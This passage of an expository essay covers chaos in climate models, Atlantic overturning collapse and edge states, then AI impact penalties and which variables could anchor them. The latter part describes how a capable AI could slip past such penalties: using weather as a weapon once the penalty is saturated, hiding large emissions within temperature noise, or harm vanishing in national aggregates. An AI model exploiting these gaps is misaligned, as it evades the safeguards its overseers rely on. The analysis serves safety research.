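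Nabergall and colleagues reject the claim that mathematics proves this to be the normal case. Frigg and Smith's side relies on the idea of structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its trajectories the same. Many nonlinear systems lack this property. But Nabergall and colleagues point out that this means only that some nearby equations behave differently, with no minimum on how soon or by how much. It does not imply anything like the butterfly effect, in which almost all nearby starting states lead to very different outcomes, and do so exponentially fast. There is also no natural way to measure what share of all nearby equations would behave differently enough to matter.

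A frictionless pendulum, for example, is structurally unstable because adding even the slightest friction will eventually stop it. But if the friction is slight enough, a forecast that ignores it will be accurate for a very long time.

Frigg and Smith's side also relies on an example in which the logistic map represents a forecaster's model and a very slightly different equation represents the truth. The forecaster's ensemble soon gives misleading probabilities. This proves that the problem can occur, but the logistic map is unusually sensitive to changes in its parameter, and Wormell and Gottwald's results suggest that averages over many different parts usually respond more smoothly. Nabergall and colleagues add that climate modellers rarely see small adjustments to a model change its climate much. They conclude that researchers have to check each model and each use separately.

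Frigg and Smith (2022) reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail. They maintain that errors in a structurally unstable model's equations limit in principle how well it can forecast probabilities. That is a reasonable warning about detailed forecasts, such as the odds of extreme rainfall in one city decades ahead. It is much less convincing as a general argument against large-scale averages, because structural instability alone does not mean that a small error in the equations would change those averages much.

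For those averages, the larger differences between existing models are a more practical concern. Kumar and Ganguly compared 30 runs of one model with single runs of 30 different models. The different models agreed less than the runs of the one model did, at every scale and for both temperature and rainfall. For global temperature, the spread between models was about as large as the spread due to chaos for the first decade or two, but after 2030 it was larger and kept widening.

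## When averages diverge too: the Atlantic overturning circulation

In the climate ensembles described so far, runs with the same forcing had very different weather but nearly the same global temperature. If the climate has two lasting regimes, however, a small difference in the starting state can determine which one a run ends up in, and the runs' averages can then differ for centuries.

The best-studied candidate is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC. This system of currents carries warm surface water north through the Atlantic and returns cold water south at depth. It moves about 17 million cubic metres of water a second (17 sverdrups) past the latitude of Florida and helps keep northern Europe mild.

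### How salt can sustain two regimes

The circulation depends on surface water sinking in the North Atlantic, where the water is dense because it is cold and salty. The circulation itself carries much of that salt north from the tropics. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, so the northern water becomes lighter and sinks less, which weakens the circulation further. Oceanographers call this the salt-advection feedback. It also helps sustain a strong circulation, which keeps bringing salt north.

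The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that two connected boxes of water, one tropical and one northern, are enough to produce two regimes. In a simplified version of his model, the temperature difference between the boxes is fixed and would drive a flow of strength 1 by itself. The salinity difference s opposes this flow, because the tropical box is saltier, so the actual flow is q = 1 − s. Evaporation in the tropics and rain in the north increase s at a rate f, while the flow reduces it by exchanging water between the boxes:

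ds/dt = f − |1 − s|s

The vertical bars mean that a flow in either direction reduces the difference. When f is 0.2, the model has three steady states:

| Flow, q | Salinity difference, s | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.28 | Returns |
| 0.28 | 0.72 | Moves away |
| −0.17 | 1.17 | Returns |

The circulation behaves like a ball rolling on a landscape with two valleys, one for the strong regime and one for the weak regime, in which the flow is slightly reversed. The unstable state is the top of the ridge between them. A regime's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the ball rolls into that regime's valley, and the ridge is the boundary between the two basins. A flow that starts at 0.29 recovers to 0.72, while one that starts at 0.27 ends up in the weak regime.

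As f rises, the strong valley and the ridge move closer together. They meet and disappear when f reaches 0.25, leaving only the weak valley. Reducing f slightly then does not restore the strong flow, because the weak valley exists for every f above zero.

Full climate models can behave similarly. *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-of-the-Art Global Climate Model* (2023) reports that the circulation in one such model collapsed and recovered at very different levels of forcing, and that sea ice played an important part in the recovery. *Feedback Processes causing an AMOC Collapse in the Community Earth System Model* (2024) reports that the salt-advection feedback contributed most to the collapse in the same model.

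### Ten runs of the same future

Researchers usually make the circulation collapse in a model by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic. *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G* (Romanou, Rind and colleagues, 2022) reports a collapse without this added water. The team ran a NASA climate model ten times under an intermediate emissions scenario, with identical forcing and slightly different starting states. The circulation weakened at first and then recovered in eight runs, though at different times. In the other two, it almost stopped in the northern Atlantic and stayed that way for about 800 years.

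The runs separated after 2090, when carbon dioxide began to rise more slowly. Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2023), in *The role of internal variability and feedbacks controlling AMOC stability*, attribute the split to local feedbacks and to chance variation in how much sea ice drifted and melted. These mattered most in the Irminger Sea, between Greenland and Iceland. Melting ice there reduced evaporation, which normally removes fresh water and leaves salt behind. The surface water became less salty and therefore less likely to sink.

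Orbe, Rind and colleagues compared the two groups of runs in *Atmospheric Response to a Collapse of the North Atlantic Circulation*. They found that by 2400 the world's winters were about 1 degree cooler in the collapsed runs, and the northern jet stream was stronger and further north. In Kay and colleagues' 30 runs, chaos made global temperatures differ by only about 0.4 degrees. Averaging over a decade or a century would hardly reduce the gap between the NASA runs, because it persists from year to year.

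Other experiments with the same model suggest why the runs diverged in this scenario. Orbe and colleagues examined runs in which carbon dioxide was suddenly doubled or tripled. After 150 years, the circulation had recovered with doubled carbon dioxide but had collapsed with tripled carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide in the intermediate scenario peaks between these levels, at 643 parts per million, about 2.3 times the preindustrial level.

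Romanou and colleagues described both outcomes as stable after 400 years, but the weak circulation later recovered. The experiment shows that global averages can differ for centuries under the same forcing, though it doesn't prove that the model has two permanent regimes.

### Finding the ridge

In a climate model, the ridge between two regimes is a boundary in a space with one dimension for each of the model's variables. In *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025) located part of this boundary in PlaSim-LSG, a simplified global climate model with about 100,000 variables.

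With carbon dioxide fixed at its 1995 level of 360 parts per million, the model had a strong regime of about 16 sverdrups and a weak one of less than 2 in the northern Atlantic. Each lasted throughout a 4,000-year run. In the weak regime, parts of the Northern Hemisphere were more than 10 degrees colder, northern Europe was drier, and the tropical rain belt was further south.

To find the boundary, Börner and colleagues took one starting state from each regime and made nine blends of the two, mixing every variable in the same proportion. The blend with 10% of the weak state returned to the strong regime and the other eight went to the weak one, so the boundary lay between 10% and 20%. They narrowed this interval tenfold by making nine new blends within it, and repeated the process until they had two very similar states on opposite sides of the boundary. They ran the model from both states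 until the runs separated, then began blending again from where the runs had ended.

This procedure keeps a simulation close to the ridge, which it would otherwise leave. After about 200 simulated years, the simulation settled into an edge state, which is like a mountain pass. A ball placed exactly on the ridge rolls along it down to the pass, but the slightest push to either side sends it into a valley.

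The edge state was chaotic. Its circulation strengthened and weakened by up to 10 sverdrups about every 120 years as sea ice retreated and advanced in the Labrador Sea, west of Greenland. When ice covered that sea, it prevented water from sinking and kept the circulation weak. When the ice retreated, the ocean lost heat to the air, water sank again and the circulation strengthened, until fresh water and ice returned. Following the edge state for 1,400 years required simulating about 70,000 years in total.

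A basin boundary can also be much more intricate than a simple ridge. In some climate models it is fractal, which means that the two basins interleave at ever finer scales. If measurements of the starting state have an error of δ, the share of starting states whose outcome remains in doubt is roughly proportional to

δ^α

For a smooth boundary, α is 1, so measuring ten times more precisely removes 90% of the doubtful cases. For a fractal boundary, α is smaller. If α were 0.1, the same improvement would remove only about 21% of them, and halving their number would require measurements about a thousand times more precise. Börner and colleagues saw folds in the boundary that suggest it may be fractal, but they didn't measure α.

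### When the strong regime disappears

In the journal version of the study, Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2026) compared the model at carbon dioxide levels of 285, 360 and 460 parts per million. At the two lower levels, the model had both a strong and a weak circulation regime. At 460, the range of states that the strong circulation moved through had expanded until it touched the edge state. After such a collision, which mathematicians call a boundary crisis, the strong circulation will eventually shift to the weak regime.

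One run at 460 parts per million took about 2,700 years to collapse. It kept a fairly strong circulation for 1,300 years, then fell below 5 sverdrups and went through six large swings. It recovered to 22 sverdrups before collapsing. Börner and colleagues call the remains of the strong regime and the edge state a "ghost state", because runs can linger there although neither part is stable any longer.

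The two-box model shows why a regime that no longer exists can still delay a collapse. Just after the strong valley disappears, the landscape is almost flat where it used to be, and the time needed to cross this flat part is about

π / √(f − 0.25)

The delay is 31 time units when f is 0.26 and 314 when f is 0.2501. In the two-box model, all runs that start from the old strong regime have about the same delay for a given f. In a chaotic model, the delay also depends on when a run happens to reach a state from which it can leave that regime.

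Börner and colleagues tested this with eleven runs at 460 parts per million that started from similar states near the ghost state. The circulation collapsed after 400 to 500 years in some runs and only after more than 6,000 in others. In two runs, it had not collapsed after 7,000 years. The collapse was sometimes abrupt, with no apparent warning in the preceding circulation.

These results don't fully prove that the strong regime had disappeared. The basin boundary might instead have moved, leaving the old strong states in the weak regime's basin while a strong regime survived elsewhere. Börner and colleagues think this less likely, because their simulation along the boundary crossed into the former strong region and the run from the strong region crossed the other way. They expect the two surviving runs to collapse eventually.

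They also ran ten simulations from 1995 to 3000 under each of three emissions scenarios:

| Emissions | Atlantic circulation |
|---|---|
| Low | Stayed strong in every run |
| Intermediate | Stayed strong in some runs and collapsed in others |
| Higher | Collapsed in every run |

In the intermediate scenario, global temperatures differed by up to 1 degree depending on the state of the circulation. Carbon dioxide stayed above 460 parts per million there after 2050, so the runs that still had a strong circulation in the year 3000 may not have collapsed yet. With higher emissions, the forcing changed so quickly that the runs passed straight through the region of the ghost state, and the circulation collapsed within a century of beginning its abrupt decline.

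The starting states for these runs came from different times in a 2,000-year simulation, so they differed by much more than a rounding error. The eleven runs at 460 parts per million are better evidence that small differences can matter, because their starting states were much closer together.

Börner and colleagues suggest that an edge state could also explain the split in the NASA model. They compared three runs from each model using differences in salinity across the Atlantic. The NASA run that recovered late turned back in the same region where PlaSim-LSG has its edge state. This is fairly weak evidence, partly because they chose the PlaSim-LSG runs for their resemblance to the NASA ones. PlaSim-LSG also leaves out the drift of sea ice, which helped split the NASA runs, so the details of the mechanism must differ.

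### What remains predictable

Lorenz's second kind of prediction uses only the conditions a system runs under. It fails near a basin boundary because the long-run average depends on which side of the boundary the system starts on. The averages in Lorenz's three-equation model and the logistic map can jump when a parameter changes slightly, but here two runs can have different averages even when all their parameters are the same.

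Forecasters can still estimate the probability of each regime. Suppose that a fraction p of runs collapse and that collapse lowers the global temperature by D. If we ignore the ordinary variation within each regime, the standard deviation between runs is

D√(p(1 − p))

If D is 1 degree and p is 20%, this is 0.4 degrees. Averaging each run over a longer period doesn't reduce it as long as the regimes last. The mean of all the runs would be 0.2 degrees below the temperature of the strong regime, a value that no single run would have.

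More runs of the model give a better estimate of p, but they don't make the outcome of any single run more certain. Two collapses in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval for p of about 3% to 56%. Reducing the typical error in the estimate to 5 percentage points would take about 64 runs.

The odds of a collapse within a given period can also be predictable. Just beyond a boundary crisis, chaotic systems often leave their previous state at a roughly constant average rate. If the average wait were 3,000 years, about 28% of runs would collapse in the first thousand years, but nobody could tell far in advance which ones. Eleven runs are too few to show whether PlaSim-LSG collapses at a roughly constant rate.

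This loss of predictability occurs only in a certain range of conditions. In PlaSim-LSG, the circulation was similar across all runs when emissions were low, and again when they were higher. Some aggregates, though not the temperature of northern Europe, also stay almost the same in both regimes. Börner and colleagues found that the total heat carried towards the poles by the ocean and atmosphere was nearly identical in the strong, weak and edge states, because the atmosphere made up for the change in the ocean.

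### How close is the real ocean to a boundary?

The boundary crisis in PlaSim-LSG happens at a carbon dioxide level that the world could reach within two decades, but Börner and colleagues warn against treating their runs as forecasts. The model has a very coarse grid and fixed ice sheets, and the scenarios changed only carbon dioxide. Its simplified treatment of sea ice and sinking water may exaggerate the swings near the boundary. No one knows whether the real climate has such a crisis.

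Estimates of the warming that would start a collapse range from 1.4 to 8 degrees, with 4 degrees as the central figure. van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, argue that no single temperature may be meaningful, because the speed of the change matters too. They raised carbon dioxide to about four times its preindustrial level at three different rates in a detailed climate model:

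| Rise in carbon dioxide per year (parts per million) | Circulation | Global warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stayed strong | 5.5 degrees by the end |
| 2.5 | Collapsed | 2.0 degrees when the collapse began |
| 5.0 | Collapsed | 2.0 degrees when the collapse began |

The real rate averaged 2.6 parts per million a year between 2015 and 2025. When the model warmed slowly, the surface and the deep ocean became lighter at the same pace, so surface water could still sink. Increased evaporation and retreating sea ice also helped it sink. When the model warmed quickly, the surface became lighter faster than the deep ocean did. In the two-valley picture, the whole landscape moves sideways. The ball can follow a valley that moves slowly, but if the valley moves too quickly, the ridge passes under the ball and leaves it in the other valley.

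The temperatures in this experiment depend on a large correction. The model's circulation is probably too stable, so van Westen and colleagues added 0.45 sverdrups of fresh water to the North Atlantic throughout. Without warming, the circulation collapses when about 0.5 sverdrups is added, which is around 65 times the present melting of Greenland's ice. Under an intermediate emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with 0.45 sverdrups added but recovered with 0.18. There was only one run at each rate, which is too few to measure how much chance affects the result. In the Live Science article *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*, the oceanographer Jenny Mecking says the study alone is not enough to set a safe limit on the rate.

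Results from other models are less alarming. In 2026 Oliver Mehling and Jost von Hardenberg, who had both worked on the edge-state study, took part in an experiment that added Greenland's meltwater to a different model. The circulation weakened strongly but did not shut down, according to Live Science's *Greenland meltwater will drive a 'strong weakening, but not a shutdown'*. Sybren Drijfhout, an oceanographer who was not involved, cautioned against generalizing from one model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged in 2021, with medium confidence, that an abrupt collapse before 2100 was unlikely.

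Evidence that the real circulation is weakening became stronger in 2026. *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC* (2026), a review by Stefan Rahmstorf, Levke Caesar and others, concludes that several lines of evidence strongly support a past and continuing slowdown due to global warming, though its size and timing remain uncertain. Continuous measurements cover only about two decades, too short a period to separate the effect of warming from natural swings. The latest measurements still show a weakening, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Latest AMOC data continues to show a weakening trend* (2026).

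Indirect estimates go further back. Rahmstorf (2026) reports that Winkelbauer and colleagues found a weakening of about 15% over three decades in 17 ocean reconstructions, and that Bell and colleagues found about 14% from the heat passing through the ocean's surface. *Satellites show some of the strongest evidence the AMOC is weakening* (Luhn 2026) reports a slowdown of 18% in 40 years, also based on the heat the ocean releases. All three figures are roughly 5% per decade, but they are not fully independent, since at least two rely on the ocean's heat loss.

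We can't tell from a weakening how close the circulation is to its tipping point. In the two-box model, the strong flow falls from 1 to 0.5 as f rises from zero to the tipping point, but almost half of that fall comes in the last fifth of the rise. After a modest decline, the tipping point could therefore still be distant, or a faster decline could be about to begin.

Some researchers look instead for signs that the circulation is recovering more slowly from disturbances. The strong valley flattens as it approaches the ridge, so a ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom. In the two-box model the recovery rate is √(1 − 4f), which falls from 0.45 at f = 0.2 to 0.2 at f = 0.24. Rahmstorf describes a study by Ben-Yami and colleagues that found such signs of lost stability in observed sea temperatures but not in climate models' simulations of the same period. One possible explanation is that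 the models are too stable.

But this method assumes that the ocean stays close to equilibrium, which may not be true while carbon dioxide is rising so quickly. Börner and colleagues also point out that it can't distinguish runs that will collapse from runs that won't when both have the same forcing. An early decline by itself can't distinguish them either, since the circulation in the NASA model also weakened in the runs that later recovered.

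## Which variables could carry a penalty on an AI's impact

Impact penalties are meant to prevent harmful side effects. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an AI tasked with painting all cars pink. Self-copying machines could do the job, but they might keep spreading after the last car was pink. Nobody can list every such side effect in advance, so researchers hope to build AIs that avoid large side effects in general. The penalty has to be based on some set of variables, though, and chaos rules out the most obvious choice.

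### Why penalising every change does not work

Arbital points out that every act changes everything that comes after it, at least very slightly. Since the atmosphere amplifies tiny disturbances, a penalty on how much of the world ends up different would be close to its maximum for nearly any action an AI could take.

A penalty that is the same for every act can't affect which act the AI chooses. Suppose an AI can score 0.9 with a harmless plan and 1 with a harmful one, and that either plan incurs the same penalty m for disturbing the weather. Doing nothing scores zero. The AI chooses the harmful plan if m is less than 1 and does nothing if m is more than 1, so no value of m makes it choose the harmless plan.

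*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the same dilemma. Some proposals compare the world with one in which the AI acts normally until the present moment and then stops, rather than one in which it never acts. This doesn't help, because acting and not acting at that moment also lead to different weather.

Tests might not reveal the problem, because, as Arbital warns, an AI in training may have a simple model of the world in which most acts affect only a few things, so the penalty seems to work. A more capable version could realise that every act affects everything, and the penalty would then stop restraining it. Such an AI might even use the weather as a weapon, because if it is going to rearrange the whole atmosphere anyway, deliberately sending a hurricane somewhere would add nothing to its penalty.

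### Comparing predictions instead of outcomes

In 2012 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguished two ways to measure how much switching on an AI changes the world:

expected size of the difference = E|W_on − W_off|

difference between predictions = |P(W | on) − P(W | off)|

Here W is whatever the penalty tracks, E is an average over everything the AI is unsure about, and P is a probability. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of ten equally likely coasts, and switching on the AI sends it to a coast drawn independently from the same ten. The coast it strikes with the AI on then differs from the coast it strikes with the AI off 90% of the time, so the expected difference is large. But the prediction for each coast is 10% whether the AI is on or off, so the predictions don't differ.

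A penalty on the second quantity applies to deliberate changes to the weather but not to accidental ones. If the AI steers the hurricane towards a particular coast, the probability of it hitting that coast rises from 10% to nearly 100%.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, apply this reasoning to an election. An AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and partly because of this, he votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins. They argue that the AI's effect on the result shouldn't count as a high impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election.

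The two predictions agree only if the AI can't tell where its small disturbances will lead. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued that chaos usually prevents it from telling. When a well-mixed system has many random inputs, changing one of those inputs leaves the distribution of outcomes the same, much as a coin still lands heads about half the time if the thrower's hand shakes.

To illustrate this, he imagined that a hurricane occurs whenever an odd number of small events happen. Changing any one event always changes the outcome. But if n other events are independent and each has a probability q, the change alters the hurricane's probability by only

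|1 − 2q|^n

With a thousand other events, each with a 1% chance, this is less than two parts in a billion. The AI's act would noticeably change its forecast only if the AI were almost certain about nearly all of the other events.

Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, gives a more general version of the argument for systems that mathematicians call mixing. In these systems, for any two broadly described events A and B,

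P(B at time t | A now) → P(B) as t increases

A tornado can therefore depend on a butterfly's flap, in that it would not have occurred in an otherwise identical world without the flap, even though its probability is the same either way. The two probabilities become exactly equal only after an infinite time, but Park notes that they become indistinguishable in practice much sooner.

This reply has limits. Until the system has mixed, which takes about two weeks for large weather patterns, the AI may be able to foresee some of its effects. If the Atlantic circulation were close to the boundary between two regimes, an AI with good enough measurements might foresee that a small push would change the climate for centuries. Small acts can also have large, predictable effects through people. An AI that answers a mathematical question might realise that its answer will complete a proof and make a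 new technology possible.

Another objection on Arbital is that penalising only foreseeable effects might allow an AI to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Penalising changes in aggregates largely solves this problem, because the AI can predict that deaths in the city will rise from 100 a day to 130 even if it can't predict which people will fall ill.

### Turning many variables into one penalty

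Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's objective as

U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R is the penalty and μ sets how much the penalty matters. They put an upper limit on u, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous success. For the baseline, they imagine that the signal to switch on the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty compares predictions for the world in which the signal arrives with predictions for the world in which it doesn't.

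"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses coarse-graining to keep the exact positions of atoms out of the comparison between worlds. Two worlds count as the same if each variable on a long list falls within the same band in both. The paper's examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A real list would need millions or billions of variables, so that a powerful AI could hardly change the world without disturbing some of them.

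One of their formulas for the penalty is

R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

where V is a complete list of values and the maximum is over all possible lists. Taken literally, this formula fails when the variables are noisy. With just four variables, each equally likely to fall in any of 100 bands, there are 100 million possible lists, and each has a probability of one in 100 million. An AI could move the world to entirely different values, but if these were just as spread out as before, R would still be only one in 100 million.

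Adding up the differences over all the lists causes the opposite problem. Evidence from many variables accumulates, so with a billion independent variables, a predictable shift in each of about one thirty-thousandth of its normal spread would make the two worlds fairly easy to tell apart. Even the waste heat from the AI's computers might then lead to a substantial penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein say softer versions of their formula might work. One possibility is to compare each variable separately and penalise the largest difference, which avoids both problems.

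*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that existing impact measures require an agent to observe the state of its environment, which is impossible in a complex, open-ended world. Armstrong and Levinstein's version requires less, because it uses the billions of variables only to define which worlds count as the same and doesn't need precise measurements of them. But the AI has to estimate the probabilities, so the penalty depends on the quality of its estimates.

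### Air pressure, polar nights and share prices

For any variable in the penalty, it matters how much it varies naturally, how far ahead anyone can predict it, and how strongly it responds to deliberate interference. Here are Armstrong and Levinstein's four examples, along with global mean temperature:

| Variable | Natural variation | Horizon for exact values | What would clearly change it |
|---|---|---|---|
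| Air pressure in Dhaka | Small, apart from seasons and storms | About two weeks | Control of the regional weather |
| Night brightness at the South Pole | Large, from moonlight, cloud and auroras | Days for cloud and auroras, centuries for the Moon | Bright lights nearby or overhead |
| Io's rotation | Drifts by about one part in a billion per century | Far longer than a penalty needs | Moving Io |
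| Shanghai closing prices | Grows with time | Very short | Almost anything that affects business |
| Global mean temperature | About 0.1 degrees from year to year | Perhaps a few years | Hundreds of billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide |

The air pressure in Dhaka comes from the weight of the air above the city. It is less steady than the pressure in a sealed box, because weather systems move air in and out, but it is hard to change on purpose. Raising the Earth's average pressure by one hectopascal, a thousandth of its normal value, would take about 10 kilograms of extra air for every square metre, or 5 trillion tonnes. If an AI pumped air into Dhaka alone, the air would flow straight out again.

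Some very harmful acts would therefore also hardly change the pressure. Burning enough fossil fuel to release 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would add at most about 270 billion tonnes to the weight of the atmosphere, because the oxygen in that carbon dioxide comes from the air. The average pressure would rise by no more than 0.05 hectopascals, far less than it changes in a passing storm. Dhaka's pressure would mainly help to catch an AI that had taken control of the weather.

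The South Pole has one night a year, which lasts for months. Moonlight makes it many times brighter for about two weeks in every month, but astronomers can calculate the moonlight centuries ahead and subtract it. The remaining brightness depends mainly on clouds and on auroras, which follow storms on the Sun. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) attributes those storms to turbulence in the Sun's atmosphere, so they too are hard to predict. Large mirrors in orbit over the pole or a great deal of dust in the air would noticeably change the brightness, but a lamp beside the sensor could have a bigger effect than a disaster on another continent.

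Share prices in Shanghai respond to far more of what people care about, including wars, epidemics and new inventions. But nothing pulls a price back to a fixed level the way heat loss to space steadies the planet's temperature. If daily changes are typically 1% and independent, the typical change is about 16% after a year of 250 trading days and about 50% after ten years. AI Impacts adds that markets are probably "anti-inductive", meaning that traders who discover a pattern remove it by acting on it.

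The typical size of the daily changes is a better candidate than the price. If the changes follow a bell curve, a year of prices is enough to estimate it to within about 4.5%, so a rise from 1% to 1.2% would stand out. But real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, as well as long calm and turbulent periods, so a rise of that size could easily be natural.

Share prices also respond to harmless successes. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that news of anything the AI has done could affect economic policy and the future of AI, which would leave the AI with no useful low-impact actions. They suggest excluding the AI's message from the comparison so that only other effects count, though the message could still be dangerous.

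### Io and the chaos of the planets

Io is the steadiest of the four. *Tides and dumbbell dynamics* (2021) notes that it rotates once per orbit, which takes about 42 hours. The orbit changes slightly because Io and Jupiter raise tides in each other. *Quantification of Tides in Giant Planets from Observations* (2026) reports an estimate that Io's orbital rate is increasing by 0.14 parts in ten billion per year, which over 116 years put it 55 kilometres ahead of where a constant rate would have. This estimate may be more uncertain than it suggests, because it assumes that Jupiter responds the same way to tides of every frequency. According to *Long-term evolution of the Galilean satellites* (2020), Io is now moving towards Jupiter but will start moving away in about four million years.

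Planetary orbits are also predictable for a very long time, but not forever. In *Is the Solar System stable?*, Laskar (2012) explains that the inner planets are chaotic, with errors growing about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position becomes 150 metres after ten million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, after a hundred million. *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences* (2024) gives a similar limit of 90 to 150 million years for an initial error of one centimetre. Geologists who date rocks by changes in the Earth's orbit reach their limit sooner, at about 50 million years.

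Beyond this horizon, astronomers can only estimate the odds. Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next five billion years 2,501 times from almost identical starting states. In most runs the orbits kept changing shape much as they do now. The main exception was Mercury, whose orbit sometimes became very elongated. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) reports that Mercury's eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a very elongated ellipse, passed 0.9 in 21 runs, or 0.8%. Six of these ended in a collision with Venus.

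Newer simulations support these odds. *On the long-term stability of the Solar System* (2022) included weak disturbances from passing stars, and 30 of its 2,880 runs became unstable. Mercury hit Venus in 24 of them and escaped from the Solar System in another, together 0.9% of all runs. The share of runs in which the two planets collided was more than three times as high as in the earlier set, so the outcome of an instability is less certain than its frequency.

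In one of Laskar and Gastineau's runs, the disturbance spread to Mars and made collisions with the Earth possible. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) found no such case in 1,600 runs and raises the question of whether the earlier calculation handled Mercury's close encounters accurately enough. The counts alone can't answer it, because an event with a chance of one in 2,501 would be absent from 1,600 runs about half the time.

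A small change to the equations affects these odds much more than a small change to the starting state. General relativity turns Mercury's orbit by an extra ten-thousandth of a degree a year, which keeps it further from a resonance with Jupiter. When Laskar left out this effect, Mercury's eccentricity reached 0.9 in more than half of 1,000 runs. The outer planets move much more regularly. However, *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) argues that they too could become unstable if the dying Sun loses mass in uneven bursts.

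An earlier experiment by Laskar shows that well-chosen tiny changes can bring about an otherwise unlikely outcome, which matters if an AI might use chaos on purpose. He ran a simulation for 500 million years, then continued it from that position and from four others 15 metres away. He kept whichever run gave Mercury the most elongated orbit and repeated the process. After 13 rounds, covering less than 3.5 billion years, Mercury's orbit was elongated enough for the planet to hit Venus.

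Nobody could do this to the real Mercury by planning 500 million years ahead. Errors would grow by a factor of about 10^50, so the planner would need to know positions to about 10^−39 metres, far less than the width of a proton. Steering with repeated measurements and corrections would be easier. An AI steering the weather would likewise have to keep correcting its forecasts and interventions, which would leave much more for a penalty to detect.

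All of this happens far too slowly to matter for a penalty that covers a few decades. The problem with using Io is that it responds to almost nothing an AI might do on Earth. Permanently changing its rotation by one part in ten billion would require changing its orbit by as much as the tides do in seven years, which would take about 9 × 10^20 joules, or a year and a half of the world's energy use. Observing Io could reveal that an AI was dismantling Jupiter's moons, but probably too late for people on Earth to stop it.

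### How much carbon dioxide a thermometer can miss

Global temperature is steady and responds to something harmful that people actually do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 degrees, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. The natural spread in a single year's temperature is about 0.1 degrees. (This fits Kay and colleagues' ensemble, in which 30 runs differed by about 0.4 degrees in total, since the range of 30 values from a bell curve is typically about four times their standard deviation.)

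One year's reading can therefore easily hide

0.1 / 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 220 billion tonnes

which is more than five years of the world's emissions. An AI could cause that much pollution, and the thermometer would still show an ordinary year.

Averaging over 30 years makes the warming from smaller emissions detectable, because warming from carbon dioxide lasts for centuries while natural swings partly cancel out. If the correlation between one year's temperature and the next is 0.6, a 30-year average varies about as much as an average of 7.5 independent years, with a spread of 0.037 degrees. Designers can also compare simulations with and without the AI's emissions. With M runs of each kind, the typical error in the difference between the two averages is the spread of one run multiplied by √(2/M).

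| What designers compare with the baseline | Emissions as large as the typical error (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| One year's temperature | 220 |
| A 30-year average | 80 |
| One year, averaged over 50 runs with the AI and 50 without | 44 |
| A 30-year average over the same runs | 16 |

The first two rows assume that the baseline temperature is known exactly. Detecting the effect of a billion tonnes on a single year's temperature would take about 100,000 runs of each kind, or about 13,000 with 30-year averages. Starting each pair of runs from the same state would not help for long, because the weather in the two runs becomes unrelated within weeks.

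But the designers can calculate the warming without noisy simulations, by multiplying the emissions in the AI's plan by 0.45 degrees per 1,000 billion tonnes. A coal power station that emits five million tonnes a year for 30 years warms the world by about 0.00007 degrees. No thermometer could detect this, but the predicted temperature is still higher with the power station than without it. An error in the 0.45 would make the penalty somewhat too large or too small, but it would not hide the effect.

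The penalty for such a small change would still be tiny. If temperature is divided into bands 0.1 degrees wide, emitting a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide changes the probability of any one band by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the danger that many low-impact AIs could together have a high impact. A thousand AIs that each emitted a billion tonnes would warm the world by 0.45 degrees.

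Global temperature is also a poor measure of most local harm, however precisely we can predict it. Poisoning a city's water supply might kill a million people without warming the planet. Such harm would be much easier to detect in an aggregate over a smaller area. If a city normally has about 100 deaths a day, give or take 10, and poison kills another 30 people, the increase is three times the normal variation. In a country of 100 such cities whose death counts vary independently, the daily total typically varies by about 100, so the same 30 deaths would be hard to notice.

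A variable is more useful the more strongly it responds to harm relative to its natural variation, so the steadiest variable isn't necessarily the best choice. This favours many medium-sized aggregates, such as deaths in each city or electricity use in each region, over a few global ones. Setting the threshold slightly higher prevents most of the extra false alarms that would come from watching a huge number of variables. Among a billion independent measurements that follow a bell curve, the largest chance deviation is typically only about six standard deviations.

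Lindner and colleagues point out that even coarse variables can reflect the accidental effects of chaos, such as a change in a region's weather. This is a serious problem for a penalty on actual outcomes, but much less so for a penalty that compares predictions. They also warn that a more advanced AI might need to change how it represents the world to predict it better, and designers could then lose control over how coarse the variables are.

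### Totals that depend on a few large events

Some totals remain unsteady even when they add up thousands of events, as with the energy released by earthquakes. An earthquake one magnitude higher releases about 32 times as much energy but is only about ten times rarer. Each magnitude therefore contributes about three times as much to the total as the one below it, so the total depends mostly on the few largest earthquakes.

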